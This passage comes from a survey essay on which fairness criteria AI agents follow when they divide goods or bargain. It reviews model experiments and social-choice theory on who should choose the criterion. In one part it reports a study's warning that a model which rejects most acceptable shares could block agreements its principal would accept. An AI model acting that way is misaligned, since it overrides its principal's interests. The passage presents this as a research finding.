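| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 (best model) | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan TurboS, May 2025 (most efficient model) | 0.45 | 69 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, August 2025 (lowest score) | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |

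Shi and colleagues call the models utilitarian because they concentrated work on a few recipients. But the study measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it gets. If every task is worth the same, moving one between recipients leaves total welfare unchanged, so a utilitarian has no reason to favour productive recipients. If each additional task is worth less to a recipient than the last, total welfare is highest when tasks are distributed evenly.

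The payment rule makes the label even less suitable, because choosing productive recipients tends to reduce the recipients' total welfare. Recipients earn a commission whether or not they succeed, and a failed task can produce another commission for someone else. Fifty tasks produce 50 commissions if recipients always succeed, but about 100 if they succeed half the time and the mayor keeps reassigning failed tasks.

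A defender of the label could count the benefit to the town of getting the tasks done. A utilitarian would then add the value of the completed work to the recipients' welfare and subtract the costs. But the study measures efficiency as the ratio of tasks completed to cost, which can be higher when less work is done. Completing 40 tasks at a cost of 1 gives a ratio of 40, while completing 50 at a cost of 2 gives 25. The second is better for the town if the ten additional tasks are worth more than the extra unit of cost.

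The models were not good at maximising efficiency either. The most efficient one reached 69, compared with 122 for the simple rule based only on past efficiency. Random choice had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models. Grok 4, from July 2025, was barely more efficient than random choice (35 compared with 34) and distributed the work much less evenly.

Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests a better explanation. At the start, the mayor sees each recipient's results on general ability tests. Several of the lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept giving work to recipients with impressive test results even when cheaper recipients were doing better, which is closer to hiring on credentials than to maximising welfare.

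The researchers also report that models became more utilitarian when they had to give shorter explanations. In their detailed results for nine models, requiring the shortest explanations made the distribution of work less equal in eight cases but raised efficiency in only five. A loss of equality without a gain in efficiency is hard to describe as utilitarian. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality made the distribution more equal on average and lowered efficiency.

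### How old the evidence is

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced several times.

| Study | Models | Release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4 (main results) | June 2023 |
| Hosseini and Khanna | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | First half of 2024 |
| Cookson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 |
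| Shi and colleagues | 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | March to September 2025 |

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is newer and includes the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Terra, but the study concerns judgements about one's own share.

Some of these findings are probably more outdated than others. The failures to find an equal division are a poor guide to what today's models would do, because a current model can write a short program that checks all 256 ways of handling four items. Choices from a list depend less on the ability to search, but they could still change with training, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro already differed sharply in 2024.

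A test of current models should therefore state the payoffs of every option and make the main criteria disagree. Existing problems often don't do this. In Moore and colleagues' main scenarios, the product always selects the equal proposal. In Hosseini and Khanna's list for two people, it selects the same division as the sum, (80,40). The four deals between two firms described earlier would separate the criteria, because equality, the minimum, the product and the sum each select a different deal. Researchers could give the same list to people and models, vary the order of the options, and ask some participants for the fairest deal and others for the one they would recommend.

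## How language models act when they have a stake

Unlike a model that picks from such a list for two strangers, an agent in a negotiation has a stake in the outcome. Researchers study this situation by having language models play a game or advise a player. The payoffs are imaginary, but the choices can still show whether a model follows a welfare criterion, serves its own side or does neither consistently.

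### High scores that fit every criterion

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 one-shot scenarios. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The scenarios describe the consequences in words, without numbers. A model reads each scenario once from each side and recommends an action each time. It succeeds if the two actions together produce the largest total payoff.

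Fifteen models missed that outcome in 39 per cent of cases. Their scores ranged from 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Opus to 0.33 for Qwen3 30B.

| Game | Scenarios | Average success | What success requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Usually, both swerve |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | Both take a risk that pays only if the other takes it too |
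| Coordination | 180 | 80% | Both choose the same option |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 141 | 47% | Both choose the same option, though each prefers a different one |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | Both choose the option that is best for everyone |

A high score does not show which criterion a model follows, because all the games are symmetric. Maximising the sum, the minimum or the product selects the same outcomes in 90 per cent of the scenarios, including every scenario outside Chicken. Even in Chicken, mutual swerving usually gives a sum at least as high as when only one side swerves. One-sided swerving gives a higher sum in about 6 per cent of the Chicken scenarios, or roughly 23 of the 1,535 scenarios across all games. A model that always protected the worse-off side would therefore score almost as well as one that maximised the sum.

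Low scores are also ambiguous, because they may reflect loyalty to the player the model advises. The weapons scenario is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an adviser loyal to the minister would recommend accelerating. Such loyalty may explain why Grok 4.1 Fast reached mutual cooperation in only 2 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Changes in how the games are presented are more revealing. If a model compared the two players' payoffs by a fixed criterion, stating those payoffs as numbers should make little difference. But when Cobben and colleagues added the numbers to the stories, success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, about 91 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas ended in mutual defection. The models' cooperation evidently did not come from adding up or comparing the two players' payoffs.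 A utilitarian could still have a good reason to cooperate more in the stories, because they mention patients, voters and others whose payoffs are not in the game.

The researchers also classified the written reasoning of four models. When the models reached the best total, they used utilitarian and Rawlsian arguments more often, and arguments about maximising their own payoff less often. Both kinds of moral argument recommend the same action in nearly all these games, so this does not show which one matters more.

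### Mediators, messages and contracts

Cobben and colleagues then tested whether five short additions to the story would improve the results of six of the models. The most effective, in which a respected mediator privately recommended an action, raised the success rate from 0.62 to about 0.93. But the researchers had chosen that action themselves, by finding the outcome with the largest product of gains. The improvement therefore shows that models follow advice after somebody else has applied a criterion. In the running example, the mediator would first have to choose between B and S.

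Two of the additions did harm in Chicken. In the first, models were told that the other side had promised to swerve, and in the second, that it had signed a binding contract to do so. Going straight is then the most profitable reply, and models that had looked considerate when they risked a crash often chose it at the other side's expense. Because both sides received the same assurance, crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with the promise and 38 per cent with the contract. A model that maximised the lower of the two payoffs would have kept swerving, because going straight while the other side swerves leaves that side worse off than if both swerve.

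### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and their most common offer is half. Araujo and Uhlig had six models play both parts, with sums from $10 to $10,000.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept, on average |
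|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

These answers do not fit any of the main criteria. The minimum and the product both select an equal split of the money, and the sum is the same for any accepted split. Under all three, accepting any offer above zero is better than rejecting it, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Mistral's refusal to take much less than half looks more like how people punish a stingy offer.

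The offers also depended on factors outside the criteria. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the smaller Llama's offer by about 13 percentage points and raised Gemma's by about 6. The offers changed more when the money belonged to someone else. Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 92 per cent of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended giving away about 20 per cent when advising a person in the same position. Three other models also kept more for a person they were advising, by 5 to 13 points on average. A model's generosity with its own imaginary money therefore doesn't reliably predict how generous it will be with a principal's money.

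But trying to keep more can leave the user with less. If people reject offers below 25 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, those who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when dealing with another person would lose about 92 per cent of what they could have earned, because most of their offers would be rejected. Generous offers can also have a selfish motive. Mistral advised one player to keep $1 and give away $9 to make acceptance more likely.

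Five of these six models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones. In the larger set of models Affonso tested, Anthropic's offered between 40 and 50 per cent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

### Judging and trading one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* compares models with people who answered the same questions. In each problem, four pirates divide ten items, and the participant learns what their bundle is worth. Han and colleagues asked the participant either whether the bundle was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap it with another pirate's.

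Models held out for more than people did. In one comparison, every share met at least one of three standards: a quarter of the total value, a quarter after adding one more item, or the maximin share. When participants could see every bundle, people accepted 86 per cent of these shares and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19 per cent. When they could see only their own bundle, people accepted 80 per cent and the model accepted 33 per cent. Han and colleagues warn that an agent that holds out like this could block agreements its principal would happily have accepted.

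In one version of the swapping problem, participants also knew how the other pirates valued the bundles. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never made a swap in which they lost and another pirate gained, while a substantial share of people did.

A swap that leaves me worse off and you better off can be the right choice under every criterion. Suppose my bundle is worth 60 to me and 80 to you, and yours is worth 50 to me and 40 to you. Swapping changes our payoffs from (60,40) to (50,80). The sum rises from 100 to 130, the minimum from 40 to 50 and the product from 2,400 to 4,000. A model that refuses every swap of this kind is not applying an impartial criterion, although an agent acting only for its principal would be right to refuse.

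The wording of the question affected which standard the models used. In their written reasoning, three models mostly checked for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. A developer could therefore change an agent's apparent idea of fairness just by asking it to approve a deal rather than choose one.

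*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found a similar mixture of loyalty and mutual benefit. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups, and each was told to get the best payoff for its own group. In 120 votes, each on a single offer, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. In the other 83 votes, the representative whose group would lose always voted no.

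Finding a good offer was harder. Two of the four plans benefited every group, yet the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When it could see how many groups each plan would benefit, it chose one in 31 of 60. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, representatives voting by majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. Requiring unanimity protected the minority, as only two offers passed and both helped everyone.

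### Repeated play

In repeated games, players can share the gains by taking turns, but early models were bad at this. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky against a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two players chose different options about half the time.

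GPT-4 could recognise the pattern, though. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round as a player and from the third as an outside observer. When it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns in the sixth round. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of prompt also made human partners more likely to think they were playing with a person.

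Newer results are mixed. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) finds that letting models talk helps them in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but worsens their coordination in Bach or Stravinsky. Perhaps talking helps players promise not to cheat but also lets them argue about whose favourite to choose. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that copies of the same model do well when their interests coincide, but some do badly when they need to take different roles, because they reason alike. Cobben and colleagues likewise found that pairing different models raised success in Bach or Stravinsky by about 6 points, since two copies often both insist on their own side's favourite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixed pairs did 13 points worse.

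The last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a useful test of motive. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate once the other can no longer retaliate, but a player applying a welfare criterion has the same reason to cooperate as in any other round. Affonso found that in ten-round games Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly always in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last. Its opponents were fixed programs, some of which defected, so part of that decline may have been retaliation.

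Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its opponents' defections, so it was not simply maximising the sum in each round either. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a defector gives a total of 5 for that round, while defecting in return gives 2. But an agent applying any of the criteria could retaliate to discourage further defection.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents told to maximise their own payoff over several rounds tended to maximise the total payoff instead, and that fairness was central to their reasoning. Testing them on the running example, where maximising the total conflicts with fairness, would show which mattered more.

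Another experiment suggests that models do not respond to payoffs consistently enough to be following any criterion. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026; a different Han) multiplied every penalty in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling does not change which choice is best according to the sum, the minimum, the product or self-interest.

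| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". A developer who instructs an agent to be fair should therefore check how the agent responds to that instruction at different stakes.

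### Players compared with outsiders

When models had no stake, they tended to give each item to whoever valued it most. When they did have a stake, they stopped doing this with their own items and refused swaps that would have moved a bundle to someone who valued it more. In both positions, most models were better than people at finding changes that benefit everyone. The simplest explanation is that models look for mutual gains either way, but favor themselves or their principal when interests conflict.

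The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and problems. A fair comparison would test one model on the same payoffs, both as an outsider and as a player.

### A test that would separate the criteria

Suppose two firms can agree on one of six deals, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Deal | Sum | Product | Minimum | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20,1) | 21 | 20 | 1 | An agent serving only firm 1 |
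| (18,4) | **22** | 72 | 4 | An agent maximising the sum |
| (13,7) | 20 | **91** | 7 | An agent maximising the product |
| (9,8) | 17 | 72 | **8** | An agent maximising the minimum |
| (6,6) | 12 | 36 | 6 | An agent that insists on equal payoffs |
| (3,12) | 15 | 36 | 3 | An agent serving only firm 2 |

Researchers could present the list to the same model in three roles. As an outsider, it picks a deal for two firms it does not represent. As a decider, it represents one firm and its choice is final, so fear of rejection cannot explain the choice, as it can explain a generous ultimatum offer. As a negotiator, it must name the same deal as another agent, so its choice also depends on what it expects the other agent to name. If a model picked (13,7) as an outsider and (20,1) as firm 1's decider, it would be applying a fairness criterion as an outsider and setting it aside to benefit the firm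 it represents.

Each model should represent firm 1 in half the trials and firm 2 in the other half. A model that follows an impartial criterion will choose the same deal whichever firm it represents, while one that favors its own firm will choose (20,1) for firm 1 and (3,12) for firm 2. The researchers should also vary the order of the deals and of the firms, and present the payoffs both in a story and as bare numbers.

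As a further check, both firms' payoffs can be multiplied by the same number. This should not affect a model's choices, so any change measures how unreliable those choices are. Multiplying only firm 2's payoffs by four makes the criteria favor different choices again.

| What the model follows | Original choice | The deal it should choose after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (18,4) | (3,12), now worth (3,48) |
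| Product | (13,7) | (13,7), now worth (13,28) |
| Minimum | (9,8) | (18,4), now worth (18,16) |
| Loyalty to firm 1 | (20,1) | (20,1), now worth (20,4) |
| Loyalty to firm 2 | (3,12) | (3,12), now worth (3,48) |

The prompt has to specify whether firm 2 now has four times as much at stake or has only started reporting in a smaller unit. Someone who maximises the sum should switch deals in the first case but not in the second. A model that switches in both cases is adding up the figures without accounting for their units.

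Small changes to the list would test other distinctions. If firm 1 had an alternative worth 4, the egalitarian criterion would select (13,7) instead of (9,8), while leximin would still select (9,8). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (13,7), the outcome closest to equal fractions. The product selects it too, so distinguishing the two would require a different list.

The running example is enough of a test for repeated play, because only an agent that maximises the product should alternate between B and S. GPT-4 played the symmetric version, where even perfect turn-taking would not have shown which criterion the model followed.

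## Who should choose the criterion

Someone has to decide which criterion an agent should follow, even if a test can reveal which one it does follow. The main candidates to make that decision are the developer, each principal, the affected public, a regulator or standards body, and the agents themselves. In the running example, the choice of decision-maker could determine who gains, because principal 1 does best if the agents maximise the sum and principal 2 does best under the egalitarian criterion.

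### Five candidates

| Who chooses | Who is left out | What happens if two of them choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Users and everyone their agents deal with | Agents from different companies may fail to coordinate |
| Each principal | The other principal and third parties | The dispute over outcomes becomes a dispute over criteria |
| Affected public | Non-voters and outvoted minorities | Agents from two communities bring rival criteria to the same deal |
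| Regulator or standards body | People abroad and groups without access to the process | Cross-border deals fall under two standards |
| Agents | Possibly every human party | The agents must bargain over the criterion and may reach no deal |

The best argument for letting the developer choose is that it cannot avoid choosing, because training gives an agent some way of handling conflicts of interest even if nobody planned one. One company's decision can also make a great many agents compatible with each other. The main objection is that a company has no mandate to settle a moral dispute for everyone else. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* that developers should not simply build in their own moral beliefs when a technology affects so many people. Some developers publish their rules, which opens the rules to criticism but leaves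 the decision with the company.

Developers already delegate part of the choice to the people who rate a model's answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that researchers have recruited raters through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and think whom to ask deserves more attention. How developers combine the ratings matters too. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice between each pair of answers. Answers are then ranked by how many of these comparisons they win, so a 51 to 49 majority counts as much as a 99 to 1 majority.

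Each principal has a good claim to choose the criterion because it bears the result and can tell its agent what it wants. But a principal that knows its position can pick whichever criterion favours it, so letting each choose would bring the two principals no closer to agreement.

The case for letting the affected public choose the criterion is strongest where AI helps to run institutions that people can't easily leave. Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that these AI systems must meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to the worst-off. The main objection to a public vote is that a majority can choose a criterion that benefits it at a minority's expense.

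A regulator or standards body could require every company to use the same criterion, which would prevent the mismatches that arise when developers choose separately. It could also protect people who are not party to a deal. A public body may have to take the lead, because companies that agreed among themselves on how their agents divide the gains from trade might break competition law. Its main weakness is that it would set rules without knowing the details of individual deals, and a rule that suits the division of radio spectrum may be a bad one for two neighbours. Large firms also often have more influence over technical standards than small suppliers do.

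The agents know the most about their particular deal and can adapt to their partner. But an agent's choice has no moral authority, and may depend on accidents of training or on which agent bargains harder. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. They suggest avoiding this situation if possible, or at least designing the systems to make conflict less likely.

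### Choosing an AI's rule behind a veil

Weidinger and colleagues tested one way for the public to choose the criterion. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others. Participants chose between two rules for an AI assistant, which were to help the members with the worst fields or to maximise the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, as in Rawls's thought experiment, and the rest chose afterwards.

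In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. The veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. If half of the informed participants had chosen this, for example, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did. The 9.3 estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the two largest studies gave the smallest effects.

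The researchers then assigned participants a new field and asked them to choose again for a hypothetical round. The table covers participants in the second study who would have gained by switching.

| Original choice | Repeated it after choosing behind the veil | Repeated it after choosing with full information |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

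A developer could use this as evidence that people will continue to accept a rule that favours the worst-off when they lose out under it. It is also relevant to whether people choose such a rule only to insure themselves. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in participants' choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

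The wording also mattered. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, and the veil had no significant effect on choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need a description to think about fairness, but the phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have steered them towards one answer.

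Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' study could choose only between two rules. The groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments usually preferred to maximise the average subject to a floor, an option that Weidinger and colleagues did not offer but recommend testing. The studies therefore support giving some priority to the worst-off over simply maximising the total, but they don't show whether to do so with leximin, the Nash product or a floor.

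### A redistribution rule learned from votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people voted on rules after playing under them. Four players received coins in each round, with one often getting more than the others. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent before a "referee" divided it among the players.

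The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games. They then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win as many simulated votes as possible, and tested the rule on new groups of people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for money. The table shows how three rival rules would divide the fund if a rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and three poorer players each put in both of their 2 coins, making a fund of 17.6.

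| Rival rule | Basis of division | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule when starting positions were most unequal. It won 63.3 per cent of the vote against human referees who had been trained and were paid for each vote they won.

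The three poorer players could have used their majority to vote to take as much as possible from the rich player. Koster and colleagues in effect tested this with a second AI rule, trained on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid the fund mainly to the poorer three. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of the participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the original rule.

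The rich player was safe from the majority partly because the others needed that player's contributions. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as a few disabled applicants for public housing, would lack this protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the training objective. They also present the method as a way to develop policies, which elected officials would still have to adopt.

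### Voting on the criterion itself

The players in that experiment voted on complete rules for dividing money. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making*, participants instead vote on what an AI policymaker should aim for, and the policymaker then designs the rules. The example is a game in which players pick apples from trees that never grow back if the players strip an area bare. The policymaker sets tax rates and shares the revenue equally. Its aim is to maximise

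η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the player with the fewest),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. An η of 1 gives the sum and an η of 0 gives the minimum. Slides for the project, *Social Environment Design (SED)*, describe a version with seven simulated players who vote on a parameter *p* instead. This selects from the same family as the inequality aversion α described earlier (*p* equals 1 − α), so it also includes the product.

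Zhang and colleagues published code but no experimental results, so their proposal is not yet evidence about what people would choose. Their example also sets η to the players' average selfishness, meaning how much weight each player gives to its own apples rather than its neighbours', instead of holding a real vote. This is a strange substitute, because a selfish player with few apples would want the policymaker to maximise the minimum.

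In the running example, B scores 1 + 4η on this formula and S scores 2 + 2η, so B wins if η is above 1/2. Principal 1 would vote for η = 1 and principal 2 for η = 0. The average of their votes is 1/2, where B and S tie. People who already know their positions can thus vote on a parameter just as selfishly as on the outcome.

Later work has not always used a vote. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains an AI system to set taxes in a simulated economy of four agents and judges the results by equality multiplied by productivity, a measure the researchers chose themselves.

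### What social choice theory can contribute

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, because training on human feedback already combines preferences. They argue that combining them openly would make the result fairer and people more likely to accept it. They also expect a wider range of people to notice more mistakes.

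One of their proposals would make the welfare criterion explicit. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They would use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the people affected, then combine the ratings using a stated welfare function. Anyone could then see whether the developer had used the sum, the minimum or the product, and argue for a different one.

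Policymakers can also use the theory to identify voting methods that are easy to manipulate. Suppose three people want η to be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. If the policymaker uses the average, 0.5, the first person can lower it to 0.4 by asking for 0, and this would switch the choice in the running example to S. The median is 0.6 whether or not the first person exaggerates. Conitzer and colleagues give the same example with ratings of an answer, and point out that if people only want the result to be close to their own ideal, none of them gains by misreporting when the median is used.

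Another problem is that nearly identical options can split the vote. In one illustration, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. Similarly, if a ballot listed leximin and the egalitarian criterion separately, voters who want to prioritise the worst-off could split between them, allowing the sum to win.

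Social choice theory can't determine who should vote. Conitzer and colleagues discuss citizens' assemblies, elected representatives and people who speak for small children and animals, and ask whether experts' votes should count for more. They accept that these decisions also raise legal and political questions outside the theory.

### A vote needs a rule of its own

Voting on a criterion requires a method of counting the votes, and different methods can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three unnamed options, which here would be welfare criteria.

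| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
| 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| 9 | Minimum | Product | Sum |
| 4 | Product | Sum | Minimum |
| 2 | Product | Minimum | Sum |

- **Borda count** gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. The product wins with 25 points, against 24 for the minimum and 20 for the sum.
- **Instant run-off** eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is the product. The sum then beats the minimum by 12 votes to 11.
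- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time. The sum beats the minimum 12–11, the minimum beats the product 13–10, and the product beats the sum 15–8. Since these results form a circle, the method drops the narrowest, and the minimum wins.

Whoever picks the counting method could therefore pick the criterion. A vote on the counting method would need its own counting method, and so on. Bargaining has the same problem, since the parties need a procedure for reaching agreement. In practice, the regress stops at a procedure that people already accept, such as a legislature's rules or the terms of a marketplace. Theorists have looked for a more principled way to stop it.

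### Bargaining over bargaining rules

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme studied two self-interested parties who each name a bargaining rule and demand what that rule would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded, then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes. They repeat this as long as their demands remain incompatible.

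An earlier example with two firms shows what happens. The Nash rule selected (100, 70) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selected (76.9, 76.9). Suppose firm 1 names the Nash rule and firm 2 names the other:

1. Firm 1 demands 100 and firm 2 demands 76.9, which is more than they can have together.
2. They discard outcomes that give firm 2 more than 76.9. The Nash rule still selects (100, 70), because removing options it did not select makes no difference to it. But firm 2's best possible gain is now smaller, so its own rule lowers its demand to 71.9.
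3. In later rounds, firm 2's demand falls to 70.6 and then 70.2, and approaches 70.

The same procedure gives the results for the other combinations.

| | Firm 2 names Nash | Firm 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 names Nash | (100, 70) | (100, 70) |
| Firm 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky | (76.9, 70) | (76.9, 76.9) |

Firm 1 does better by naming the Nash rule whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 ends up with 70. Van Damme proved more generally that the Nash solution is the only rule that is an equilibrium in every such bargaining problem, meaning that if both parties name it, neither can gain by naming another.

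The result depends heavily on which rules the parties may name. They may name only rules that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, and that do not leave a party worse off when its opponent becomes more cautious. The sum, the egalitarian criterion and leximin are not scale-invariant, so the theorem excludes them before bargaining starts. The result therefore cannot persuade someone who thinks payoffs are comparable and that the comparison matters.

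The procedure of discarding outcomes is also a rule that someone has to choose. In the bottom-left cell of the table, the firms' demands are compatible, so firm 1 gets 76.9, although it could have had 100 without firm 2 getting less. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can violate Pareto-optimality in this way, and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in both van Damme's procedure and an alternative by Chun.

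The Nash solution also has support from work that does not rely on selfish bargaining. According to Vartiainen (2007), a 1997 paper by Border and Segal sets conditions on how an arbitrator should rank bargaining rules, and its analysis favours Nash's. But an arbitrator would first have to accept those conditions. Van Damme's result, like the model of alternating offers, predicts what self-interested parties would agree to, which may not be fair to the weaker one.

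### Rules that would select themselves

Another response is to ask whether a voting rule would win if a society used it to choose among voting rules. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, regard a rule that fails this test as inconsistent, because it loses by its own standard. They assume that voters care only about outcomes, so each voter ranks the rules by the outcome each would select.

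When voters use the Borda count to choose between voting rules, it can select another rule over itself. Suppose two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. If a first choice gets 4 points and a last choice gets 0, b wins with 9 points and a gets 8. A dictatorship of one of the first two voters would select a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the two rules would select the dictatorship.

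*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) proved that this problem is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships select themselves regardless of the voters' preferences and the competing rules.

Koray and Slinko object that this test is too demanding because it includes rival rules that no society would consider. They imagine a constitution that admits only certain rules, such as those that always select Pareto-optimal outcomes. Some rules other than dictatorship then pass the test. But somebody has to write the constitution, so the question of who chooses remains.

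Several rules can also pass the test at once, so passing it doesn't make a rule uniquely right. In another of their examples, 19 voters choose among four options, and four common voting methods each select a different one. When the same voters use each method to choose among the four methods, each method selects itself.

Welfare criteria behave the same way. The theorem does not restrict them, because it concerns rules that use only rankings, not payoff sizes. In the running example, the sum, the egalitarian criterion and the product would each select itself over the other two, because each ranks its own outcome highest. This consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them. People may also judge a rule by more than its results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters can object to dictatorship as such, even if it would benefit them.

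### Different criteria for different uses

It may be a mistake to look for a single criterion. Endriss and Maudet argue that the right principles depend on what an agent society is for. Besides the shared satellite and online commerce, they consider a designer who sends out several agents with the same goal and needs only one to succeed. Those agents should help whichever of them is doing best, although this would be a terrible way to divide food. Where self-interested agents need to work together for a long time, avoiding envy may matter most, because an agent that prefers another's share to its own has a reason to leave.

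*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) reaches a similar view using Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind it would probably choose different principles for an AI system that a company sells to consumers than for one that helps to run schools, healthcare or welfare.

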